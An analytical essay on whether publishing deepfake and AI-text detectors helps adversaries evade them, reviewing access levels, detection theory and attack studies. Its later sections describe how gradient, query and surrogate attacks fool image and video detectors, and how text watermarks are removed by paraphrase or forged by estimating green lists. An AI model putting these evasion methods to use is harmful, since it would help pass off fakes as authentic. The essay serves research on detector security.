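# Does Releasing Synthetic Media Detectors Help Generators Evade Them?

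## What detectors do and what it means to release one

A synthetic media detector estimates whether AI made or altered an image, video, sound recording or text. The models that produce such media are called generators. Journalists use detectors to check footage before publishing it, platforms use them to label or remove uploads, and human rights groups want them so that nobody can dismiss real evidence of abuse as fake. These users need access to detectors built by other organisations, and giving them access often lets the makers of fakes in too. To evade a detector, which means getting synthetic media classified as authentic, they can run a fake through it, alter the fake and try again, or train a generator until its output passes. Some fakes evade even detectors that no outsider has had access to, so counting the fakes that a released detector misses does not show how much evasion the release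 caused.

### Artifacts, watermarks and signed metadata

Artifact detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) distinguishes high-level traces, such as inconsistent blinking or head pose, from low-level traces in the pixels, which a viewer may not notice. Most artifact detectors are neural networks. Developers show the network many real and synthetic examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until synthetic examples score high and real ones score low.

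Since nobody put these traces there on purpose, the next generator may not leave the same ones. Compression and resizing can also weaken them. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that good proprietary detectors are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tampered with the image. They add that off-the-shelf detectors do much worse.

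A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that the generator's provider added deliberately. In images, the provider's encoder makes slight changes to the pixels and a decoder reads them back. In text, the signal is in the choice of words. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme in which the generator uses a secret key and the previous token (a word or piece of a word) to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then favours green tokens. If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, a 200-token text by a person who does not know the key should contain about 50 green tokens, give or take six. The chance that it would contain at least 80 is a few in a million. For a text with 80 green tokens, that chance is the p-value, and the detector reports a watermark when the p-value is small enough.

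A signal that the provider adds deliberately is firmer evidence than an accidental trace, but it covers only providers who add one. A fake from an open-source generator will usually carry none. An adversary can also remove the signal, for instance by paraphrasing a text, which counts as evasion here. Or they can forge the signal by making it appear in media that the provider's generator did not produce. The encoder and decoder are separate components, so a provider can release one without the other. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, notes that which attacks matter depends on what access outsiders have.

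Signed provenance metadata records how a file was made. Under the main open standard, C2PA (from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a camera or editing program attaches this record to the file as a digitally signed statement. The signature shows who signed and whether the file or statement has changed since, but not whether the statement was true. Someone with a stolen certificate can sign a synthetic image as a photograph. More often, the metadata is lost, because screenshots drop it and some platforms remove it on upload. Even when it survives, platforms may not act on it. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports an audit in which LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI-made posts, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which dates that audit to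 March 2026, adds that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

Releasing a tool that checks such signatures gives adversaries very little. They can strip metadata without a checker, and Young and colleagues see no security problem in letting any application on a device call one. The dispute over release is about artifact detectors and watermark detectors, because both contain information an adversary would want.

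### Thresholds, false alarms and rare fakes

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an item counts as synthetic. Suppose a detector gives four synthetic images the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five photographs the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.50, it misses one of the four synthetic images, a missed-detection rate of 25%, and flags one of the five photographs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 clears every photograph but misses half of the synthetic images.

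AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots catches against false positives as the threshold changes, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The example has 20 pairs of one synthetic and one real image, and the synthetic image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

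These measures don't depend on how common fakes are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If a platform has a million videos, 100 of them synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of fakes with a 1% false-positive rate will flag 90 fakes and 9,999 genuine videos, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) thought fakes were even rarer, with millions of genuine videos for each synthetic one. Synthetic media is far more common now. If one video in ten were synthetic, about ten in eleven of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

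An operator who scans everything therefore has to keep the false-positive rate very low, and many published detectors catch almost nothing at such low rates. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve artifact detectors, mostly with the weights their developers had published, on a recent mix of real and AI-made images. The best AUC was 0.624. At a false-positive rate of 5%, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the synthetic images, and at 1%, none caught more than 3.8%. They also showed that results depend heavily on the threshold. One detector, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of ordinary smartphone photographs when they set its threshold using images from an older family of generators, but 39.1% when they applied the same rule to images from recent generators. At the older threshold, it caught essentially none of the recent fakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), which uses images that circulate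 online, found that ten visual detectors caught 27.62% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 11.60% of photographs.

These are mostly academic detectors, and we can infer little from them about the best private ones. They are still relevant to the question of release because most released detectors are of this kind. An adversary gains little from studying a detector that already misses most fakes.

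### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, the detection dilemma. The dilemma is that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily adversaries can circumvent it. They held three hour-long workshops and a three-week review with ten people: three from research and development at global media organisations, two machine-learning researchers, three technology-company staff working on products or content policy, and two experts on human rights and misinformation. They then considered what invented characters, from a school bully to the technical lead of a state propaganda unit, could do with different kinds of access to a detector. The result is a careful description of the problem, informed by people who would have to deal with it. It does not measure how steep the trade-off is, and Leibowicz and colleagues present it as an account of the field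 at the end of 2020.

At the highest of the map's five levels of exposure, the developer publishes the trained model, including its weights. An adversary can then run it privately, as often as they like, and calculate which small changes to a fake would lower its score. Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that any determined adversary can hide the traces such a detector relies on, and that skilled ones can use the detector to train better generators.

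With open queries, the weights stay private, but anyone can submit media and see the result. The adversary learns only whether each attempt passes, or how it scores, and has to search for one that passes. By the paper's arithmetic, a detector that is 99.9% accurate can be evaded with about 1,000 variations of the same fake, since one attempt in a thousand gets through. This assumes that each variation is independent. Near-copies of one video tend to pass or fail together, so blind repetition could take much longer, while an adversary who learns from each answer could need far fewer attempts. The estimate is more convincing when any fake will do. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who needs a plausible face for a false profile can upload different faces, and gets past a detector that catches 90% of them after ten tries on average.

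A platform can expose its detector this much without publishing anything. If it labels or removes synthetic uploads immediately, anyone who uploads a file can see whether the detector flagged it. Delayed action reveals less, and using the detector only to compile aggregate statistics reveals nothing about any individual post.

Publishing a detector's design but withholding the trained weights exposes the detector less than releasing both. Only an adversary with research skills, data and computing power can rebuild it, and the copy will have somewhat different weaknesses. The original may still catch fakes that evade the copy. The extent to which fakes evade both is called transfer, and the less transfer there is, the safer it is to publish only the design.

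A controlled service admits only vetted users or limits the number of queries. An adversary needs a leak or a stolen account to gain access. In the paper's example, a state agency steals a reporter's password and checks a planned campaign against the detector. The agency learns something, but the host notices the traffic and locks the account. The host can't cut off access like this once the weights are public.

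Under private use, nobody outside knows the detector exists, so the adversary learns nothing. The detector still fails on unfamiliar material. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the entry that ranked first on videos made for the contest scored about 83% on them. On data from real users, who had not been trying to fool a detector, it scored about 57% and ranked 905th. The best entry on that data scored about 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

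How much each level of release helps an adversary also depends on the adversary's skill. Leibowicz and colleagues grade adversaries by their skill at evasion. A novel anti-detection actor can invent new methods, a determined one can probe a detector and combine other people's methods into something that works, and a consumer can only use a finished tool. A parallel scale covers skill at making fakes, from original research down to using an app. Published weights are of no direct use to a consumer, who has to wait for someone to turn them into a tool. In a hypothetical example from Leibowicz and colleagues, a researcher trains a generator to defeat every public detector and releases the code. A student builds it into a free video editor because the results look good, and a propagandist who uses the editor then evades detectors without trying to. Neither the researcher nor the student means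 any harm. From this they argue for a middle course between secrecy and full publication.

### What the adversary can see

Experimental papers describe exposure in terms of what the adversary can access, but they define the terms differently. "White-box" has a fairly consistent meaning, which is that the adversary can see inside the system, though NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes access to the training data and Carlini and Farid require only the weights. The meaning of "black-box" varies more. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use it for an adversary who can submit queries, and treat the case where only a label comes back as a harder variant. Milis and colleagues use it only for access to a yes-or-no answer, and call access to a p-value "gray-box". NIST uses "gray-box" for something else, such as knowing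 a model's design but not its weights. Carlini and Farid's black-box adversary cannot query the target. That is close to what Li (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, calls "no-box", although Li's adversary also lacks the training data.

So a headline about defeating a "black-box detector" could concern an adversary who gets a probability from the detector, only a verdict, or no output at all. Four plainer terms distinguish these cases.

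| Access | What the adversary gets | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The weights, or the detector's internal scores | White-box (Carlini and Farid, Milis and colleagues, NIST) |
| Score access | A number for each item submitted, such as a probability or p-value | Gray-box (Milis and colleagues); black-box (Ilyas and colleagues, NIST) |
| Verdict access | Only yes or no for each item submitted | Black-box (Milis and colleagues, NIST); label-only (Ilyas and colleagues) |
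| No access | No answers from the detector | No-box (Li, Milis and colleagues); black-box (Carlini and Farid) |

Publishing a detector's design without a trained model counts as "no access", although the adversary can use the design to build a better surrogate, a stand-in detector to practise on.

A detector that returns a score is easier to evade than one that returns only a verdict, because the adversary can see whether the last small change helped even when the fake still fails. A verdict stays the same until the fake passes. For text watermarks, Milis and colleagues found that score access is nearly as good as full access, because an adversary can estimate what each token contributes by comparing p-values with and without it. But the score also helps honest users interpret the result. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues that a detector should report its score, threshold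 and expected false-positive rate, since a bare "watermarked" encourages too much trust.

### Added evasion

The cost of a release is the evasion it adds. For a given detector and a given adversary,

added evasion = evasion rate with the detector released − evasion rate with it withheld.

Milis and colleagues measured evasion with and without access to the detector. In one test, an adversary who paraphrased watermarked text without access removed the watermark from 70.4% of the texts. The figure rose to 81.4% with access to the detector's verdicts and 99.9% with full access. Added evasion was therefore 11.0 percentage points for a detector that gives verdicts and 29.5 points for one that reveals everything. In another test, the adversary could replace only a tenth of the words. The removal rates were then 1.5% without access, 1.6% with verdicts and 72.2% with full access, so verdicts added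 almost nothing and full access added about 71 points. The two tests used the same watermark and differed only in how much of the text the adversary was willing to change.

Most attack studies report only the first term, how often someone with access to a detector can beat it. The answer is often nearly every time, which matters to anyone who relies on the detector, but the studies don't show how many of the same fakes would have passed anyway. Some pass because the detector is weak. If it misses 72% of the synthetic images in circulation, as the average visual detector did in *WildAIGC-Bench*, release can raise its miss rate by at most 28 points. Others pass after ordinary cropping or recompression, which according to Carlini and Farid often lowers the detection rate by more than ten points. An adversary can also develop an attack against a surrogate detector. Carlini and Farid did this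 and pushed the target detector's performance below chance without ever querying it.

The two rates have to come from comparable attacks. If the adversary with access also does less damage to the text or image, the difference in rates understates how much the release helps the adversary, because it leaves out the improvement in quality. This happened in the paraphrasing tests, where access to the detector's verdicts let the adversary stop as soon as the watermark disappeared, and the texts came out slightly closer to the originals.

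A difference measured in the laboratory also applies only to adversaries who try to use the detector. If one fake in twenty comes from someone able and willing to use a released detector, and doing so raises their evasion rate by 70 percentage points, evasion across all fakes rises by 3.5 points. That overall increase would grow once someone built the method into an app that more people could use.

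## What theory says about a detector the adversary can use

Few studies directly measure how much releasing a detector increases evasion, so much of the case against release rests on what an adversary could do with a detector in principle. The theory shows which conditions make a release harmful, but some of its best-known results depend on assumptions that a published detector does not meet, and others apply equally to unpublished detectors.

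### A detector as a training target

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train a generator against a detector. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which turns random noise into examples, with a discriminator, which outputs the probability that an example is real. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's output on its fakes. The discriminator then trains on the new fakes, and the cycle repeats. A discriminator is a kind of detector, so an adversary who downloads a published detector already has one of the two parts a GAN needs. The detector's score can also serve as a reward when training other kinds of generator.

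In theory, this process ends with no detection at all. Let p_real(x) be how likely an example x is among real media, and p_gen(x) how likely it is among the generator's output. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best possible discriminator outputs

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

The best discriminator gives a score of 2/3 to an image that is twice as common among real images as among generated ones, and training pushes the generator to make more images like it. Training settles only when the two distributions are identical and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

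The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum again after every change to the generator. A published detector stays fixed after release. A lemma in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) implies that a generator facing a fixed discriminator does best by producing only the examples that the discriminator scores highest, which could mean outputting the same image every time. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar collapse when the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

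A real adversary also wants the fake to look right and show a particular thing, so they will not accept the same image every time. But a fake can meet those demands without matching the statistics of real images. It only has to convince a viewer and pass one detector, and it may carry new traces that a different detector would catch.

Even a discriminator that keeps training can fail to detect fakes. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that GAN training can appear to succeed while the generator's output remains far from the real distribution. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarises the result as showing that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish the real distribution from one with only about p/ε² different outputs, where ε is how large a difference must be to count. *From Approximation to Emergence*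 (2026) concludes more generally that when a restricted class of discriminators detects no difference, either the fakes are very good or the class is too weak.

Fakes that evade one detector may not evade others. How far the evasion transfers depends on what the detectors have in common, and two detectors trained on the same images may well rely on the same traces. Researchers can test this by running the fakes through a detector that the adversary did not use. A generator trained against several public detectors at once should leave fewer traces for another detector to find, so the effects of separate releases can add up.

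### Repeated tries

The figure of 1,000 tries that Leibowicz and colleagues give for a 99.9% accurate detector is an average, and it hides a wide spread. If a detector misses a share m of fakes and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n variants passes is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a detector misses 0.1% of fakes, the adversary has a 50% chance of getting at least one fake past it after 693 tries, a 63% chance after 1,000, and a 95% chance after about 3,000.

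Correlated errors can greatly reduce an adversary's chance of success. Suppose that for 1% of fakes the detector misses a tenth of the variants, and that it catches every variant of the other 99%. The overall miss rate is still 0.1%, but an adversary who tries 1,000 variants of one fake succeeds only about 1% of the time, because most fakes have no variant that gets through. With 100 variants each of ten different fakes, the chance is nearly 10%. With one try each of 1,000 different fakes, it is 63%, the same as when errors are independent. Correlation therefore protects mainly against someone who needs one particular fake to get through.

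Rate limits work only if the detector misses few fakes and accounts are hard to get. With 20 queries, an adversary has a 2% chance of getting past a detector that misses 0.1% of fakes, but an 88% chance against one that misses 10%. An adversary with 50 accounts, each allowed 20 queries, gets the full 1,000 tries.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested a range of detectors on paraphrased text from two small language models. Five queries were enough for an adversary to fool most of them, although OpenAI's detectors held up better on news articles. Those detectors and models are now old, but the gap between five queries and 1,000 shows that a detector's headline accuracy is a poor guide to how many tries an adversary needs.

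### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People who criticise secret detectors as "security through obscurity" often have this principle in mind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies it to machine learning and tells anyone testing a defence to assume that the adversary knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace after a leak, and queries to the system should reveal nothing about the secret.

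An artifact detector has no small key that the developer can keep secret while publishing the rest of the system, because what the detector has learned about fakes is spread across its weights. If the weights leak, the developer has to train another model to replace them, and the old evasions may still work if the new model is trained on the same data. Every answer to a query also reveals something about the detector's decision boundary.

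Researchers have tried adding a secret key to image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a secret transformation of the input, and assumes the adversary knows the design, has the training data and can observe the classifier's outputs. It does not address an adversary with full access. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also uses a key, to scramble each image before classifying it. But changing the key requires retraining the model, and the paper assumes that the adversary never sees the model's outputs with the correct key, which would not be true of an open query service.

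The provider of a text watermark can publish the whole method and keep secret only the key that splits the vocabulary into green and red lists. If the key leaks, the provider can switch to a new one without retraining the generator, though texts already in circulation will still carry the old key. An image watermark that depends on a trained encoder and decoder may be harder to repair, because the secret may be in the networks' weights.

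A watermark key can still leak through the generator's output. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a small watermarked model a million times and estimated the green lists that follow 181 common words. With those lists, a person could write text that the detector classified as watermarked, and the detector's AUC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%. This forgery required no access to the detector. Publishing an ordinary watermark detector would make forgery far easier, because the detector contains the key. Some schemes, however, split the key so that the public part can only check for the watermark.

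Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing and testing systems, and it gives no reason to publish a system that has already failed the test. If an artifact detector works only while adversaries cannot study it, publishing it removes the secrecy it depends on. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) questions the blanket rule against obscurity and asks whether a system can gain security by studying its attackers and adapting to them. Leibowicz and colleagues add that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity. This supports keeping a detector secret for a time if its owner uses that time to improve it. The developer should still test the detector as if the adversary had the weights, because they may leak.

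### A limit on every detector

Another line of theory concerns the limit on how well any detector could do, however secret or sophisticated. That limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI-generated media. TV is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. For a countable set of possible texts, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each text.

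Suppose a quarter of human essays and three quarters of AI essays contain a certain turn of phrase, and the essays are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.5. A detector that flags the phrase catches 75% of AI essays and wrongly flags 25% of human ones. No detector can achieve a larger gap between those two rates, because the share of fakes that any detector catches cannot exceed its false-positive rate plus the TV.

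That limit puts a ceiling on the whole curve of catches against false positives. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate the area under the ceiling and conclude that, for every detector,

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.5, the bound on AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. The best achievable AUC can be lower than the bound, as in the essay example, where it is 0.75. The limit is stricter when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching 90% of fakes requires a TV of at least 0.89.

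Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human writing and the output of a current model. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models get better at imitating people. They estimated smaller distances for larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after sorting all tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable. Such coarse sorting can hide differences, so the estimates are a poor guide to the true distance. Today's models are far more capable, but developers train many of them to be helpful assistants, which is a different goal from writing like the average person. A watermark is an exception to any such trend because the provider deliberately makes the two distributions differ, though paraphrasing can reduce that difference.

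Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one sample to judge, such as the many posts of a social media account. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's, so the TV for a single post is 0.1. One post is almost no evidence either way. But among 400 posts from each, about 220 of the bot's and 180 of the person's will contain the phrase. Flagging every account with more than 200 such posts would miss about 2.5% of bots and wrongly flag about 2% of people.

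If the human and AI distributions differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. By Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of samples needed for detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single samples, so halving that distance quadruples the number. Pooling samples is therefore useful against bot networks but helps little with a single student essay or a single recording of a candidate. The formula also applies to the best possible detector, which would need to know both distributions exactly. An operator who mixes human and AI posts in one account makes detection harder too.

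The bound applies to secret and public detectors alike, so it limits how much secrecy can help. A withheld detector can catch at most a share of fakes equal to its false-positive rate plus the TV, so releasing it cannot increase evasion by more than that. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a release could add at most 11 percentage points to evasion of single items if the TV is 0.1, and 51 points if it is 0.5. Secrecy is therefore most useful when fakes still differ clearly from real media, and it becomes less useful as they converge.

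The bound does not show how much of that potential loss will occur. An adversary with access may find an error peculiar to one detector and exploit it without making the fake any more like real media. A retrained detector could then catch that fake. If the adversary instead uses the detector to make fakes more realistic, the TV between real and fake media falls. This reduces the maximum performance the bound allows, and retraining cannot raise a detector above that maximum.

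### Games between filter and adversary

Retraining makes detection a repeated contest, which researchers first analysed for email spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set a spam filter against a spammer who incurs a penalty for every change to a message and gains from every message that gets through. The spammer changes a message only if the gain exceeds the penalty. In one test, the spammer knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards.

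Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to counter the attack. For each message, the filter estimated how likely it was that a spammer had produced it by disguising a more obvious one. It missed 93 spam messages and raised no false alarms among 2,412 legitimate ones. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the adapted filter missed more spam, 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

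They also let both sides keep adapting. In the word-adding version, the filter's performance kept swinging back and forth. Certain innocent words became suspicious once spammers had used them heavily, so spammers dropped them, and the words came to look innocent again.

The filter's near-perfect recovery depends heavily on its detailed knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. The game assumes that both players know each other's parameters. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and instead study how an attacker could learn about a filter. Publishing a detector in full makes half of the assumption true, because the adversary then knows the detector but the defender still has to guess the adversary's costs and methods.

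Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, focus on who moves first. If both sides choose without seeing the other's move, the defender can look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone. That approach loses its guarantee once the adversary can probe the detector. Brückner and Scheffer therefore use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a model, the adversary sees it, and the adversary responds. The defender looks for the model w that minimises

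L(w, r(w)),

where r(w) is the adversary's best response to w and L is the defender's resulting loss. A developer who plans to publish a detector should judge it by this standard, and prefer traces that are costly to remove over traces that merely work well on today's fakes.

The model also covers adversaries whose interests are not the exact opposite of the defender's. A fraudster wants money and earns none from a message altered so heavily that it no longer persuades anyone. A public detector can therefore remain useful if evading it spoils the fake. But finding the defender's best move is difficult. Even the simplest linear problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently, and Brückner and Scheffer solve a special case that is much simpler in form than a modern video detector.

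### Who gains from publication

These games leave out people who never get the detector or could not use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can apply it, and on whether publication leads to a fix and how easily defenders can spread it. Attackers gain the most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

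Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. By contrast, fixing a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003 meant replacing locks building by building. A detector on a central server is closer to the software case, since its owner can update it for everyone at once. Copies that newsrooms have downloaded will remain out of date until someone replaces them.

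Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with publishing generators and the research behind them, but they give one reason against making detectors freely available. The developers of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, found that filtering its output through a detector made the remaining articles harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their argument is qualitative and considers only security. It also doesn't settle whether to release detectors, because defenders benefit from a detector as soon as they can run it, before anyone has found or fixed a flaw.

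The effect of releasing a detector depends heavily on who adapts to it. In a hypothetical example, low-skill adversaries use finished apps, middle-skill ones can run published code, and high-skill ones can build a good surrogate detector themselves.

| Adversaries | Share of fakes | Evasion, detector withheld | Evasion, detector released | Contribution to added evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 80% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
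| Middle skill | 15% | 40% | 90% | 7.5 points |
| High skill | 5% | 85% | 95% | 0.5 points |
| All | 100% | 34.25% | 42.25% | 8 points |

The middle group accounts for nearly all of the added evasion. The high-skill group evades the detector more often, but it would mostly have succeeded without the release. If the high-skill group's few fakes do most of the damage, a count of fakes will misrepresent the harm, but release still changes that group's success rate by only ten percentage points.

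If the developer retrains the detector quickly enough to cut the middle group's evasion rate from 90% to 50%, added evasion across all fakes falls from 8 percentage points to 2. Now suppose the developer does not retrain it, and someone builds the evasion method into a free app. If half of the fakes from low-skill adversaries go through the app and 80% of those evade detection, the low-skill group's evasion rate rises from 30% to 55%. This adds 20 points, bringing added evasion to 28 points, more than two thirds of it from people who have never used the detector.

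## Attack experiments on image, video and audio detectors

In most attack experiments, researchers slightly alter a finished fake that an artifact detector catches, then check whether the detector still catches it. Comparing the success of attackers with different levels of access to the same detector gives an estimate of how much a release would help them. Few research teams set out to measure that difference, but several have published enough figures to calculate it.

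### Full access

Carlini and Farid ran the best-known early tests in 2020. Their main target was a detector that another team had just released. Although trained on images from one generator, ProGAN, it also caught images from about ten others, even after compression or blurring. Carlini and Farid used the detector's weights to calculate how to change each pixel by no more than one brightness step out of 255, which is too little for a viewer to notice. These changes reduced the detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005.

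An AUC that close to zero is far worse than guessing. The detector rated an altered fake as more likely to be fake than a real photograph in only one pair out of 2,000. It still responded strongly to the patterns it had learned, and the attack used that response to make fakes score as more authentic than the photographs. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not fix this, because unaltered fakes would then pass.

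Much smaller changes were often enough. Half of the fakes passed as real after 1% of their pixels were changed by one step, and about 90% passed after 4% were changed. Carlini and Farid also designed a visible patch of noise that covered 1% of the image. Pasting the same patch onto every fake lowered the AUC to 0.08. Anyone can paste such a patch once someone with skill and full access to the detector has designed it.

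Small changes can fool a detector because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, three for each pixel. Anyone with the detector's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the detector's score, and by how much. Suppose a detector calls an image synthetic when its score is above zero, and changing any one number by one step moves the score by 0.0001. If every number changes by one step in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If each change instead follows the gradient, the effects add up and the score falls by about 15.

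Some real detectors are unusually easy to fool. Carlini and Farid fooled one with image changes about a tenth as large as those needed to fool an ordinary object classifier. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had partly learned a quirk of JPEG compression in its training images.

Recent detectors are no harder to fool. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of fake faces, using six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They ran two standard attacks with full access to the detectors, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. On average, 99.8% of the fakes that a detector had caught got past it after the first attack, and 99.96% after the second.

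So an adversary who has the weights of an undefended detector, and the skill to use them, will nearly always win.

### Score access

An adversary who cannot see a detector's weights can estimate its gradient by submitting many slightly different versions of a fake and comparing their scores. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with full access to the detector, using videos in which software had swapped or altered a face. The adversary who relied on scores still knew how the detector located and cropped faces.

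Compression weakened the basic attack because it discards fine detail, which is what the attack alters. With full access to a detector called XceptionNet, the attack got 99.85% of frames past it, but only 58.46% after JPEG compression. A stronger version used alterations that worked on average across blurred, noisy, shifted and resized copies of each frame. These changes were about three times as large, and 98.23% of frames passed after JPEG compression. About 80% still passed under heavy compression in H.264, a common format for online video. Compressing uploads therefore makes evasion harder but does not stop an adversary who prepares for it.

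The compression-resistant attack gives the fairest comparison between full and score access. The table shows the share of material that passed after JPEG compression.

| Detector | Full access | Score access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, judges single frames | 98.2% | 83.9% | 14 points |
| MesoNet, judges single frames | 99.5% | 78.3% | 21 points |
| 3-D network, judges seven frames together | 100% | 51.0% | 49 points |

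The attack caused most of this evasion, since the 3-D network caught about 92% of the same material before anyone altered it. For the first two detectors, having the weights helped more than the differences show, because the adversary with score access also had to make changes two to four times as large.

The adversary with score access also needed an average of 2,153 queries per frame. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would therefore take about 650,000 queries, and the service would have to return a probability for each one. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* that a provider can easily block this attack by limiting queries and hiding the scores. That seems right for video, but a single profile picture needs far fewer queries, and a limit strict enough to block its maker would also restrict a newsroom with a few hundred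 images to check.

An attack's success also depends on the detector's design. Levy and Liebmann (2024) tried another score-based attack in *Nearly Solved?*, a student project at Tel Aviv University. It succeeded about 70% of the time against a detector based on tiny patches of an image, and about 30% of the time against one built on CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. But the CLIP-based detector was hardly usable even on unaltered images, where its AUC was 0.64.

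None of these experiments tested an adversary who receives only a verdict.

### No access

In their last test, Carlini and Farid trained a simpler detector as a surrogate and altered fakes until it classified them as real. They then gave the same fakes to the released detector, which they had not queried while making the changes. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22, so it rated an altered fake as more likely to be fake than a real photograph in only 22 of 100 pairs. AUC doesn't measure how many fakes pass at a particular threshold, so these figures don't show how many more fakes would evade detection. But attackers clearly did not need access to the released detector to do most of the damage.

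From this they argue that withholding a detector's details is not enough. They reason that the owner of an important detector may well keep it private, which makes an attack that works without access the greater threat. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but they had the advantage of training their surrogate on images from ProGAN, the same generator that the target's developers had used. They knew which generator to use because the developers had published their method. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer withholds only the weights.

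Carlini and Farid still thought detectors were worth having, because they increase the time and skill needed to make a convincing fake. Their example was a 17-year-old who gave an invented congressional candidate a synthetic face and got the candidate's Twitter account verified, which a detector would have made harder.

Evasion can transfer between detectors that are only slightly alike. If a surrogate's gradient points the right way for 55% of the simplified detector's 150,528 numbers and the wrong way for the other 45%, the wrong changes cancel most of the right ones and leave a tenth of the full effect. The total then moves by about 1.5, compared with 15 for the full effect and 0.04 for random changes. The adversary can make up some of the difference by changing the image more.

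Attackers can use published detectors as surrogates for detectors they can't access. Neekhara and colleagues tested attacks on four detectors from the top three teams in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, all of which had released their methods. An attack designed for one detector always beat it, and beat the others between 12% and 94% of the time. Attacks failed to transfer partly because each detector crops and resizes faces differently. When the researchers made the attacks robust to these differences, the success rate against the other detectors rose to between 33.5% and 99%.

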